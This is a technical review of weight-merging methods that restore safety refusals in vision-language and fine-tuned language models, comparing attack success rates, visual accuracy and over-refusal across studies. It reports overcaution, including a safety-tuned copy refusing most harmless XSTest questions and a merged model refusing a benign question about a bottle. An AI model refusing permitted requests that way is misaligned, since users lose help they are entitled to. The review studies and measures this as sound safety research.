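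On typed requests, the merged 8B model lost 5.9% relative to its original chat model on a similar win-rate measure. Pangea lost 16.4%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 22.1% and Molmo-7B lost 44.1%, each relative to its own starting model. Dash and colleagues also tried an alternative to merging, which was to mix text-only examples into the visual training data. With 30% text, the win rate on typed requests rose from 50.2% to about 75%, roughly the same as with merging, but the win rate on images was only 54.4%.

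Text performance kept improving as $\lambda$ rose past 0.4, while visual performance levelled off. The best $\lambda$ may depend on model size. Cohere Labs plans to use the same merge on a 3.35-billion-parameter model in its *Tiny Aya Vision* project, but hasn't yet tested whether it works as well on such a small model.

Yu and Ananiadou's partial merges support the same conclusion. Their language score averages seven tests of reading, reasoning and arithmetic, and their visual score averages the six benchmarks above.

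| Model | Language: original | Language: adapted | Language: merged | Visual: adapted | Visual: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9 | 55.4 | 56.9 | 63.1 | 63.2 |

The Llama 3 merge recovered about three quarters of the lost language score and lowered the visual score by less than a point. Yu and Ananiadou also tried a more selective method, which keeps the full change in the neurons that training altered most and reduces it elsewhere. On Llama 3, the best version of this method raised the average of the two scores from 62.65 to 62.90, which is hardly worth the extra work.

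None of the benchmarks in either study tests refusals. Lee and colleagues did score a merged vision-language model on both safety and vision, but they merged it with a safety-tuned copy rather than the original chat model. The missing experiment would take little compute. One of Yu and Ananiadou's models appears to be the LLaVA-NeXT 8B that Lee and colleagues also tested. Its weights are public, so a researcher could merge it with Llama 3 at several values of $\lambda$ and run SorryBench, XSTest, MM-SafetyBench and MMBench on each version.

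### Merging fine-tuned text models with their originals

The closest safety evidence comes from chat models fine-tuned on text. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train four chat models on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) or biomedical questions (PubMedQA). As one baseline, they merged all the weights of each fine-tuned model with those of an instruction-tuned model, apparently the one it had been fine-tuned from. They then tested every version on the harmful requests in the DirectHarm benchmark, using Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses.

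The table is calculated from their scores. "Gain kept" is the share of the task improvement that remained after the merge. "Harm avoided" is the share of the increase in unsafe responses from LoRA training that the merge removed, so 1 means a return to the chat model's rate.

| Chat model and task | Gain from fine-tuning (points) | Gain kept | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 22.4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
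| Llama 2 7B, biomedicine | 17.4 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2 7B, mathematics | 11.8 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2 7B, biomedicine | 6.0 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, biomedicine | 5.6 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 4.4 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedicine | 4.4 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

In every case, the merge avoided more than half of the harm added by fine-tuning and kept at least half of the new skill. Both shares were lowest where the model had learned the most from fine-tuning. Merging may therefore work less well for vision-language models, because a model learns far more from visual training than from training on mathematics.

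Still, interpolation would probably restore a good part of a vision-language model's text-only safety. This is an inference from results on text models, and the size of the effect could be quite different after visual training.

### Merging only the layers that drift

Plain interpolation shrinks useful and harmful changes alike. SafeMERGE, Djuhera and colleagues' own method, first looks for the layers where the change seems to conflict with safety. It borrows its test from Safe LoRA:

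1. Fine-tune the chat model on the new task with LoRA. Call the update to layer $i$ $\Delta W_f^i$.
2. Train a second LoRA adapter on the same chat model, using harmful requests paired with safe responses. Call its update $\Delta W_s^i$. Djuhera and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,500 examples and kept the least harmful version.
3. Run Safe LoRA's test on each task update. This gives the cosine similarity $\rho^i$ between $\Delta W_f^i$ and its approximate projection onto the directions in $V^i$, the change that chat training made to the layer.
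4. If $\rho^i$ is at or above a threshold $\tau$, keep the task update unchanged. If it is below, replace it with $\alpha\,\Delta W_f^i + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s^i$.

Here $\alpha$ is the task update's share of the merge. SafeMERGE mixes the safety-tuned update into the flagged layers, although Roy, Patel and colleagues, whose own method comes next, describe it as reverting those layers.

The two-dimensional example used for Safe LoRA shows why that matters. In that example, the first coordinate was the safe direction, and the task update of (1, 3) had a similarity of 0.32, well below a threshold of 0.7. Suppose the safety update is (2, 0). With $\alpha = 0.7$, the merged update is (1.3, 2.1), which keeps most of what the layer learned and leans more towards the safe direction. Interpolating towards the original chat model is the same as setting the safety update to zero, which gives (0.7,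 2.1). This is smaller than the task update but points in the same direction.

These are the averages over the four models and two tasks, in percent:

| Version | Accuracy on the task | Unsafe responses, DirectHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 60.7 | 12.2 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 70.3 | 23.2 |
| LoRA, with safety examples added to the data | 70.3 | 12.0 |
| Full merge with instruction-tuned model | 67.0 | 14.1 |
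| Safe LoRA | 71.0 | 16.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 71.0 | 8.9 |

SafeMERGE kept all of the new skill on average and ended up safer than the chat model. Part of that safety gain must come from the extra safety training in step 2, since merging with the chat model alone would not be expected to make the result safer than the chat model itself. Adding safety examples to the training data, without merging, also brought harm back to the chat model's level.

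Djuhera and colleagues got better results when they flagged layers by direction, using cosine similarity, than when they flagged them by how far they had moved. Flagging by distance cut Llama 3.1's mathematics score from 78.2% to 42.1% and left 17.4% of its responses to DirectHarm unsafe. With cosine similarity, the mathematics score was 78.5% and 8.8% of responses were unsafe. Thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best, and more elaborate merging rules such as TIES and DARE had no clear advantage over a weighted average.

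A developer could apply the same steps to a vision-language model trained with LoRA. But learning to use images may push many layers away from the directions in $V$, and the method would then flag most of the backbone.

### Penalising movement in safety-critical directions

AlignMerge, from Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, works with directions in the weights instead of whole layers. It starts at an aligned chat model and looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises three costs added together:

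$$\sum_k \lambda_k\lVert\delta-\Delta_k\rVert_G^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{align}}\lVert P_A\,\delta\rVert_{F_A}^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{bud}}\big[\max(0,\,A_{\min}-A)\big]^2$$

The first penalty keeps the merged model near the specialised models, whose task vectors are $\Delta_k$. It measures distance with the Fisher matrix $G$, which gives more weight to changes that strongly affect the model's output. In the second penalty, $P_A$ selects the part of the change that lies in safety-critical directions, and $F_A$ measures how sensitive safety is to that part. The third penalty applies only when an overall alignment score $A$ drops below a set minimum.

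Suppose there is one specialised model with a task vector of (2, 2), and only the first coordinate matters for safety. A change in that coordinate costs nine times its square, and a change in the other costs just its square. If the alignment score stays above its minimum and $\lambda_{\text{align}} = 1$, the total is

$$9(\delta_1-2)^2 + (\delta_2-2)^2 + 9\,\delta_1^2$$

This is smallest at (1, 2). The method halves the change that threatens safety and leaves the other as it was, whereas plain interpolation with $\lambda = 0.5$ would halve both, giving (1, 1). This would be ideal for a vision-language model if the weight changes that add visual skill lay in different directions from those that remove refusals.

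Roy and colleagues used AlignMerge to merge safety-tuned models with task specialists in five families of text models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They report less toxic output and better ratings from a language-model judge than with SafeMERGE, TIES and two other methods, and task performance at least as good as the best specialist's. They also report a higher Alignment Quality Index, which measures how cleanly a model's activations separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. That result is less informative because AlignMerge optimises the index directly as its alignment score.

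### Why the endpoint matters

Interpolation makes a model more like the one it moves towards, so it improves safety only if that other model is safer. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned text models towards their pretrained base versions to reduce overconfidence. This worked, and some merged models were also more accurate than either original model. But scores on ToxiGen, a toxicity test where higher is safer, fell sharply.

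| Share of pretrained base | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 10% | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 20% | 58.1 | 58.0 |
| 40% | 45.9 | 58.2 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 100% (pretrained) | 43.2 | 60.3 |

With only 10% of the base model mixed in, Gemma lost 28 points on ToxiGen but less than one on IFEval, which tests instruction following. A developer who checked only ordinary abilities would have missed the drop on ToxiGen.

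Hu and colleagues argue that a merge is at least as safe as the public base model, but all nine of their Qwen merges scored slightly below the base on ToxiGen. A merged model's safety evidently doesn't have to fall between that of the two models it combines.

The Gemma curve also gives reason to doubt values like Aya Vision's $\lambda = 0.6$. With 60% of the instruction-tuned model, Gemma was barely safer than its base. If refusals followed the same pattern after visual training, they would return only very close to the chat model, where visual skill suffers most. Djuhera and colleagues report more encouraging results, and they test harmful requests, which ToxiGen doesn't cover. They also start from a chat model that further training has made less safe, which is closer to the situation of a vision-language model.

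Anyone merging LLaVA-1.5 back towards the chat model it came from should use Vicuna 1.5, not the pretrained Llama 2. The two are easy to confuse because papers on merging often call the starting model the "base", whether or not it has had chat training.

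## Merging a safety-tuned copy with a visually stronger copy

Interpolating towards the chat model should restore only refusals the chat model already had, and it also shrinks the changes made by visual training. Lee and colleagues instead trained two copies of one adapted vision-language model, one to refuse harmful requests and the other on conversations about images, then averaged their weights. The merged Llama 2 model gave unsafe responses to fewer than 1% of harmful requests, with or without images, and lost about 3 points of visual accuracy. The merged Vicuna model was about equally safe but lost 12.5 points.

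This method requires safety data and an extra model. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) points out that merging a fine-tuned text model with its weights from before fine-tuning requires neither.

### The recipe

1. Adapt Llama-2-Chat 7B to images with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe and filtered data.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the adapted model on VLGuard's training set. This is the safe copy.
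3. Fine-tune another copy on WildVision-Chat-46k, a set of conversations about images. This is the visual copy.
4. Average the two copies' weights, giving the safe copy a share of 0.4.

The first step took about 6 hours on four H100 processors, and safety tuning took about one hour. VLGuard's training set has 977 harmful images, each with one instruction and an answer that explains the harm, and 1,023 harmless images, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable instruction. About two thirds of the 3,000 or so examples therefore teach the model to object to an image or an instruction.

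If $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{visual}}$ are the changes that steps 2 and 3 made to the adapted model's weights, the merge is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.4\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + 0.6\,\theta_{\text{visual}} = \theta_{\text{VL}} + 0.4\,\Delta_{\text{safe}} + 0.6\,\Delta_{\text{visual}}$$

The merge includes the adapted weights $\theta_{\text{VL}}$ in full, so it keeps all of the original visual training and shrinks only the two later updates. For example, a weight might be 0.50 in the chat model, 0.90 after visual training, 1.00 in the safe copy and 0.85 in the visual copy. The merged weight would be 0.91. Interpolating between the chat model and the adapted weights, with a 0.4 share for the chat model, would give 0.74 and undo a good part of the change from visual training.

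The two copies' projectors also came from the same original projector, so this merge avoids the mismatch that hurt Yu and Ananiadou's models when they put the original language model back. Both copies started from the same weights and trained only briefly, so their weights are probably still close together, which is when Song and Zheng's bound on how much averaging can hurt performance is tightest.

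### Results on Llama 2 and Vicuna

The figures are percentages. "Mixed" is a model trained on VLGuard and the ordinary visual data in a single run. Dashes mark scores that don't apply or are missing from the results tables.

| Model | Text-only ASR | Image-request ASR | XSTest, harmless questions refused | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 10.4 | – | 68.0 | – |
| Adapted | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
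| Mixed | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| Safe copy | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| Visual copy | – | – | – | 64.4 |
| Merged | 0.3 | 0.7 | – | 61.6 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 11.6 | – | 27.3 | – |
| Adapted | 58.7 | 97.3 | 25.3 | 61.1 |
| Mixed | 51.1 | 8.0 | 27.8 | 60.9 |
| Safe copy | 1.0 | 1.1 | 92.8 | 39.9 |
| Visual copy | 57.6 | 93.1 | 24.7 | 61.9 |
| Merged | 0.8 | 1.1 | 31.1 | 49.4 |

Lee and colleagues call the merged Llama model's loss of visual performance minimal, which fits its drop from 64.4% to 61.6%. The Vicuna model's drop was much larger, from 61.9% to 49.4%. If they used the same 0.4 share for Vicuna, the merged model scored below the weighted average of the two models being merged, which would be 53.1%. They nevertheless describe the Vicuna result as balanced and as support for the method's generality. It does support that claim for safety, but not for preserving visual performance.

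The most impressive Vicuna result is for over-refusal. The safe copy refused 92.8% of XSTest's harmless questions, while the merged model refused 31.1%, close to Vicuna's own 27.3%. Yet the merged model's ASRs stayed about as low as the safe copy's. A hypothetical example shows how averaging could do this. Suppose a model refuses any request with a refusal score above 3. The safe copy gives a harmful request 10 and a harmless one 4, so it refuses both. The visual copy gives them 2 and 0, so it answers both. If scores mix in the same proportions as weights, a merge of 40% safe copy and 60% visual copy gives the harmful request 5.2 and the harmless one 1.6, so it refuses only the harmful request.

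It is less clear whether the merged Llama model improved in the same way, because it has no published XSTest score. In two examples, it answered harmless questions that the safe copy refused. The first asked how to blow up a balloon. The safe copy objected to a picture of a balloon, although the question came without a picture. The merged model answered, but not very well, telling the user to blow into the nozzle of the pump. The second asked for ways to kill time at an airport, and the merged model suggested some.

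The visual copy is stronger than the safe copy but only slightly stronger than the adapted model. Training on WildVision raised visual accuracy by 0.1 points on Llama and 0.8 on Vicuna. A developer might therefore be able to skip step 3 and average the safe copy with the adapted model, which amounts to keeping 40% of the safety update. This would be a useful control because it would show whether the image conversations contribute anything to the merge, but Lee and colleagues don't report it.

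### The safe copy's score of 2% on MME

The safe copy's visual accuracy of about 42% suggests that safety tuning badly damaged its vision. The three benchmarks behind that average tell a different story:

| Model | MMBench | MME | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | 65.3 | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| Safe copy | 60.1 | 2.0 | 64.3 |

Blind guessing on MME would score about 50%, so lost vision alone can't explain a score of 2%. The model must have been refusing to answer or replying in a form the scorer didn't accept. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model forgot some of its visual training, but they scored these tests by extracting an answer from each response and requiring an exact match.

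Answer format may explain the safe copy's MME score better than refusals do. VLGuard's model answers came from GPT-4, which probably gave explanations in sentences, while MME requires a plain yes or no. The safe copy does refuse 73% of XSTest's harmless questions, but it would have had to refuse nearly all of MME for refusals to explain its score. It can't have refused more than 40% of MMBench, because it got 60% right. Another safety-trained model in the study had a milder version of the same problem after preference training on image data, losing 13 points on MME, one on MMBench and none on SEED-Bench. Sorting the safe copy's MME responses into refusals, unreadable answers and wrong answers would settle the question.

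Zong and colleagues also have evidence that tuning on VLGuard preserves a model's visual ability. When they tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard alone, its average score on ScienceQA and VizWiz barely changed (61.4 before, 61.6 after), although its refusals of XSTest's harmless questions rose from 8.8% to 58.4%.

The merged Llama model scored about 58 points more than the safe copy across the three benchmarks combined. At most 8 of those points came from MMBench and SEED-Bench, unless the merged model did better on them than the adapted model. The remaining points, at least 50 or so, came from MME, so the merge seems mostly to have repaired whatever stopped the safe copy from answering two-option questions. The same fault could explain Vicuna's poor result. A fall of 37.5 points on MME alone would explain the whole gap between the visual copy and the merged model, but the Vicuna scores aren't broken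 down by benchmark.

Mixing ordinary examples into the safety-tuning data may be a simpler repair than merging, and might make merging unnecessary. Zong and colleagues found that adding 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples to the VLGuard data cut refusals of harmless questions to 19.2%, with an ASR of 6.0% on XSTest's harmful questions and a visual average of 62.8. Adding 5,000 text-only instructions instead worked nearly as well. Lee and colleagues' safe copy had no such examples in its safety-tuning data, so it is a weak baseline for the merged model.

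### Choosing the ratio

Lee and colleagues tried shares for the safe copy from 0.1 to 0.9. As the share rose, the ASRs fell and so did visual accuracy. They chose the share with the highest composite score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(100 - \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{text}} + \text{ASR}_{\text{image}}}{2}\right) + \text{visual accuracy}\right]$$

For the merged Llama model this gives (99.5 + 61.6)/2 = 80.5. The same formula gives these scores for the alternatives:

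| Model | Composite score |
|---|---|
| Adapted, no protection | 44.5 |
| Adapted, safety layers frozen | 49.4 |
| Invented model that refuses everything | 50.0 |
| Mixed | 70.1 |
| Safe copy | 70.8 |
| Merged | 80.5 |

The composite score leaves out XSTest, so over-refusal doesn't lower it unless it also hurts results on the visual benchmarks. A model that refused every request would therefore score higher than the one with frozen safety layers. This is also why the safe copy scores slightly higher than the mixed model, even though it refuses more than three times as many harmless questions. The formula counts one point of ASR as much as half a point of visual accuracy, and another developer might weight them differently.

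These flaws affect the choice of 0.4 less than the ranking of methods. At that share both ASRs were already below 1%, so a larger share could have raised the composite by at most about a quarter of a point through safety, and it would have reduced visual accuracy. Almost any sensible formula would lead to a share near the smallest one that keeps the ASRs low. Lee and colleagues chose the ratio on the same benchmarks they used to report the result, which slightly inflates it. The Vicuna result shows that another model merged at a share of 0.4 won't necessarily lose so little accuracy.

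The image tests favour the method in another way, because they all reward refusal. Their pictures don't come from VLGuard, so the merged model had to handle unfamiliar images, but no test measured how often it refused a harmless open-ended question about a photograph. In one SIUO example, the user has found discarded plastic bottles and plans to wash one and use it as a cup. The merged model refused to help because the picture showed litter. That response is safe, but it doesn't mention that the bottle might be contaminated. A person asking how to organise a clean-up of the field in the picture might get the same refusal.

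The safe copy's average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.7% gives little weight to SIUO, a benchmark where the harm lies in the combination of image and text. The safe copy had an ASR of 7.2% on SIUO, compared with 0.2% on MM-SafetyBench and 0% on FigStep. Only the overall figure is available for the merged model.

### Added safety

The merged Llama model's text-only ASR is far below Llama-2-Chat's own 10.4%, so its retained share is above 1:

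$$R = \frac{54.4 - 0.3}{54.4 - 10.4} \approx 1.23$$

It is also 1.23 for Vicuna. This safety was added rather than preserved, and the extra refusals must come from VLGuard. The result can't show how many original refusals the model kept through visual training, because a model that had lost them all and learned new ones could get the same score.

The wording of the refusals also suggests that they come from VLGuard. Llama-2-Chat tends to decline by explaining that it is "just an AI", whereas the safe copy and the merged model both open with "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", even when the request is typed. Some of Llama-2-Chat's original safety training may remain, though. VLGuard's training examples all include images, but they lowered the ASR on typed requests as well, which would be easier if the model still recognised harm and only had to learn to refuse. Zhang and colleagues'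 repair with 200 pairs suggested the same thing.

Refusals learned from text don't seem to carry over well to images. When Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only safety data, its attack success rate fell to 0% on plain AdvBench requests, but only from 90.4% to 87.0% on the image-based FigStep. Tuning on VLGuard instead lowered both rates to 0%. Merging in a model whose safety training used only text, such as the original chat model, would therefore probably do little to make the merged model safer on image requests.

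### TIES, DARE and other ingredients

A plain average can cancel useful changes when one copy raised a weight and the other lowered it. TIES tries to prevent this. It works on each copy's changes from a shared starting model:

1. Trim the smallest changes in each copy to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes to decide whether the merged change should be positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes that have the chosen sign.

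Here are three invented weights, with equal shares for the two copies:

| Change in safe copy | Change in visual copy | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.40 |
| +0.02 | +0.30 | +0.16 | +0.30 |
| +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

DARE instead drops a random part of each copy's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the others by 10, so a change of 0.03 becomes either 0 or 0.30 and is still 0.03 on average. It then merges the remaining changes, which overlap less often.

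Lee and colleagues tried both methods on the Llama copies, and also used the plain average to merge other models. They built Tulu-2-VL, a vision-language model, from Tulu 2 and gave it no extra safety training.

| Merge | Text-only ASR | Image-request ASR | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.31 | 0.72 | 61.6 |
| TIES | 0.37 | 1.76 | 60.7 |
| DARE | 0.93 | 1.37 | 61.1 |
| Safe copy and Tulu-2-VL | 1.22 | 1.79 | 61.6 |
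| Merged model and Tulu-2-VL | 1.09 | 0.98 | 63.2 |

The plain average beat TIES and DARE by about a point or less on every measure, and DARE's results would change slightly with another random draw. It is safer to conclude only that the more elaborate rules brought no benefit, as Djuhera and colleagues found with text models.

The Tulu results are more useful because the merge worked even though Tulu-2-VL and the safe copy came from different adapted models. The nearest common ancestor of their language backbones is the pretrained Llama 2. Before merging, Tulu-2-VL had ASRs of 64.7% and 95.4%. Djuhera and colleagues point out that a developer can train a safety-tuned model once and reuse it for several tasks. The Tulu merges suggest this may also be true of vision-language models, at least within one family.

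### Whether safety tuning and visual tuning conflict

Lee and colleagues argue for merging partly because they think the two kinds of training change a model in different directions. They gave harmful typed requests to the adapted model and both copies, then compared activations layer by layer. The visual copy's activations stayed similar to the adapted model's, while the safe copy's diverged from them, especially in the upper layers, where the cosine similarity dropped to nearly 0.7.

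This shows that the safe copy processes harmful requests differently, which is expected because it now refuses them. The visual copy still complies with most of them, as the adapted model did, so one would expect its activations to have changed less. Finding out what visual tuning changes would also require comparing the models on questions about images.

Comparing each copy with a third model also doesn't show whether the two copies' changes conflict. Suppose the adapted model's activations are (1, 0), the safe copy's are (1, 1) and the visual copy's are (1, 0.1). The copies' similarities to the adapted model are then 0.71 and nearly 1.0, much like the published ones. Yet both copies moved in the same direction from the adapted model, the safe copy ten times as far as the visual one.

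The mixed model still had a text-only ASR of 44.8% after training on both kinds of data at once, which gives some support to the idea that the two goals conflict. But the same run cut the image-request ASR from 96.2% to 3.1% and lowered visual accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the goals were compatible on images. VLGuard makes up less than half a percent of the mixture and contains no text-only requests, which may explain the weak result on text. Even without a conflict, merging can be useful because it lets a developer adjust the balance without another training run.

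### Later merges

Published repeats of this merge on newer vision-language models are hard to find, and the closest later work uses text-only models. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness and another to refuse jailbreaks, then merged the two in equal shares. The figures are percentages.

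| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading copy | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing copy | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Merged, plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Merged, TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| Merged, DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Refusal survived every merge, as it did in Lee and colleagues' models, but the finer skill of grading almost disappeared. The two sets of weight changes were nearly at right angles (their cosine similarity was 0.011), so they did not oppose each other overall. The refusing copy had learned from 262,000 examples and the grading copy from about 9,000, and the refusing copy's changes were four to five times as large in every layer. TIES favours large changes, and where the two copies' changes differed in sign, it kept the refusing copy's sign 73.5% of the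 time.

Dataset size isn't the whole explanation. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples as well, the plain average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly and refused 58.8% of jailbreaks. The grading test also has the same weakness as MME. Guessing among four levels would score about 25%, so scores near zero suggest that the merged models had stopped producing usable grades, regardless of what they could still recognise.

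For a vision-language merge, this is a reason to measure the size of both updates before averaging them, to test visual skills one by one, and to check that refusals survive, since they weakened when their update was smaller. Choudhary and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues as showing that one misaligned model can compromise a merge of otherwise aligned models. *AlignMerge* cites the same study for a stronger claim, that a merged model can be highly misaligned even when every source model is safe. Lee and colleagues' Vicuna merge was safe even though one of its source models was plainly unsafe, with an image-request ASR of 93.1%.
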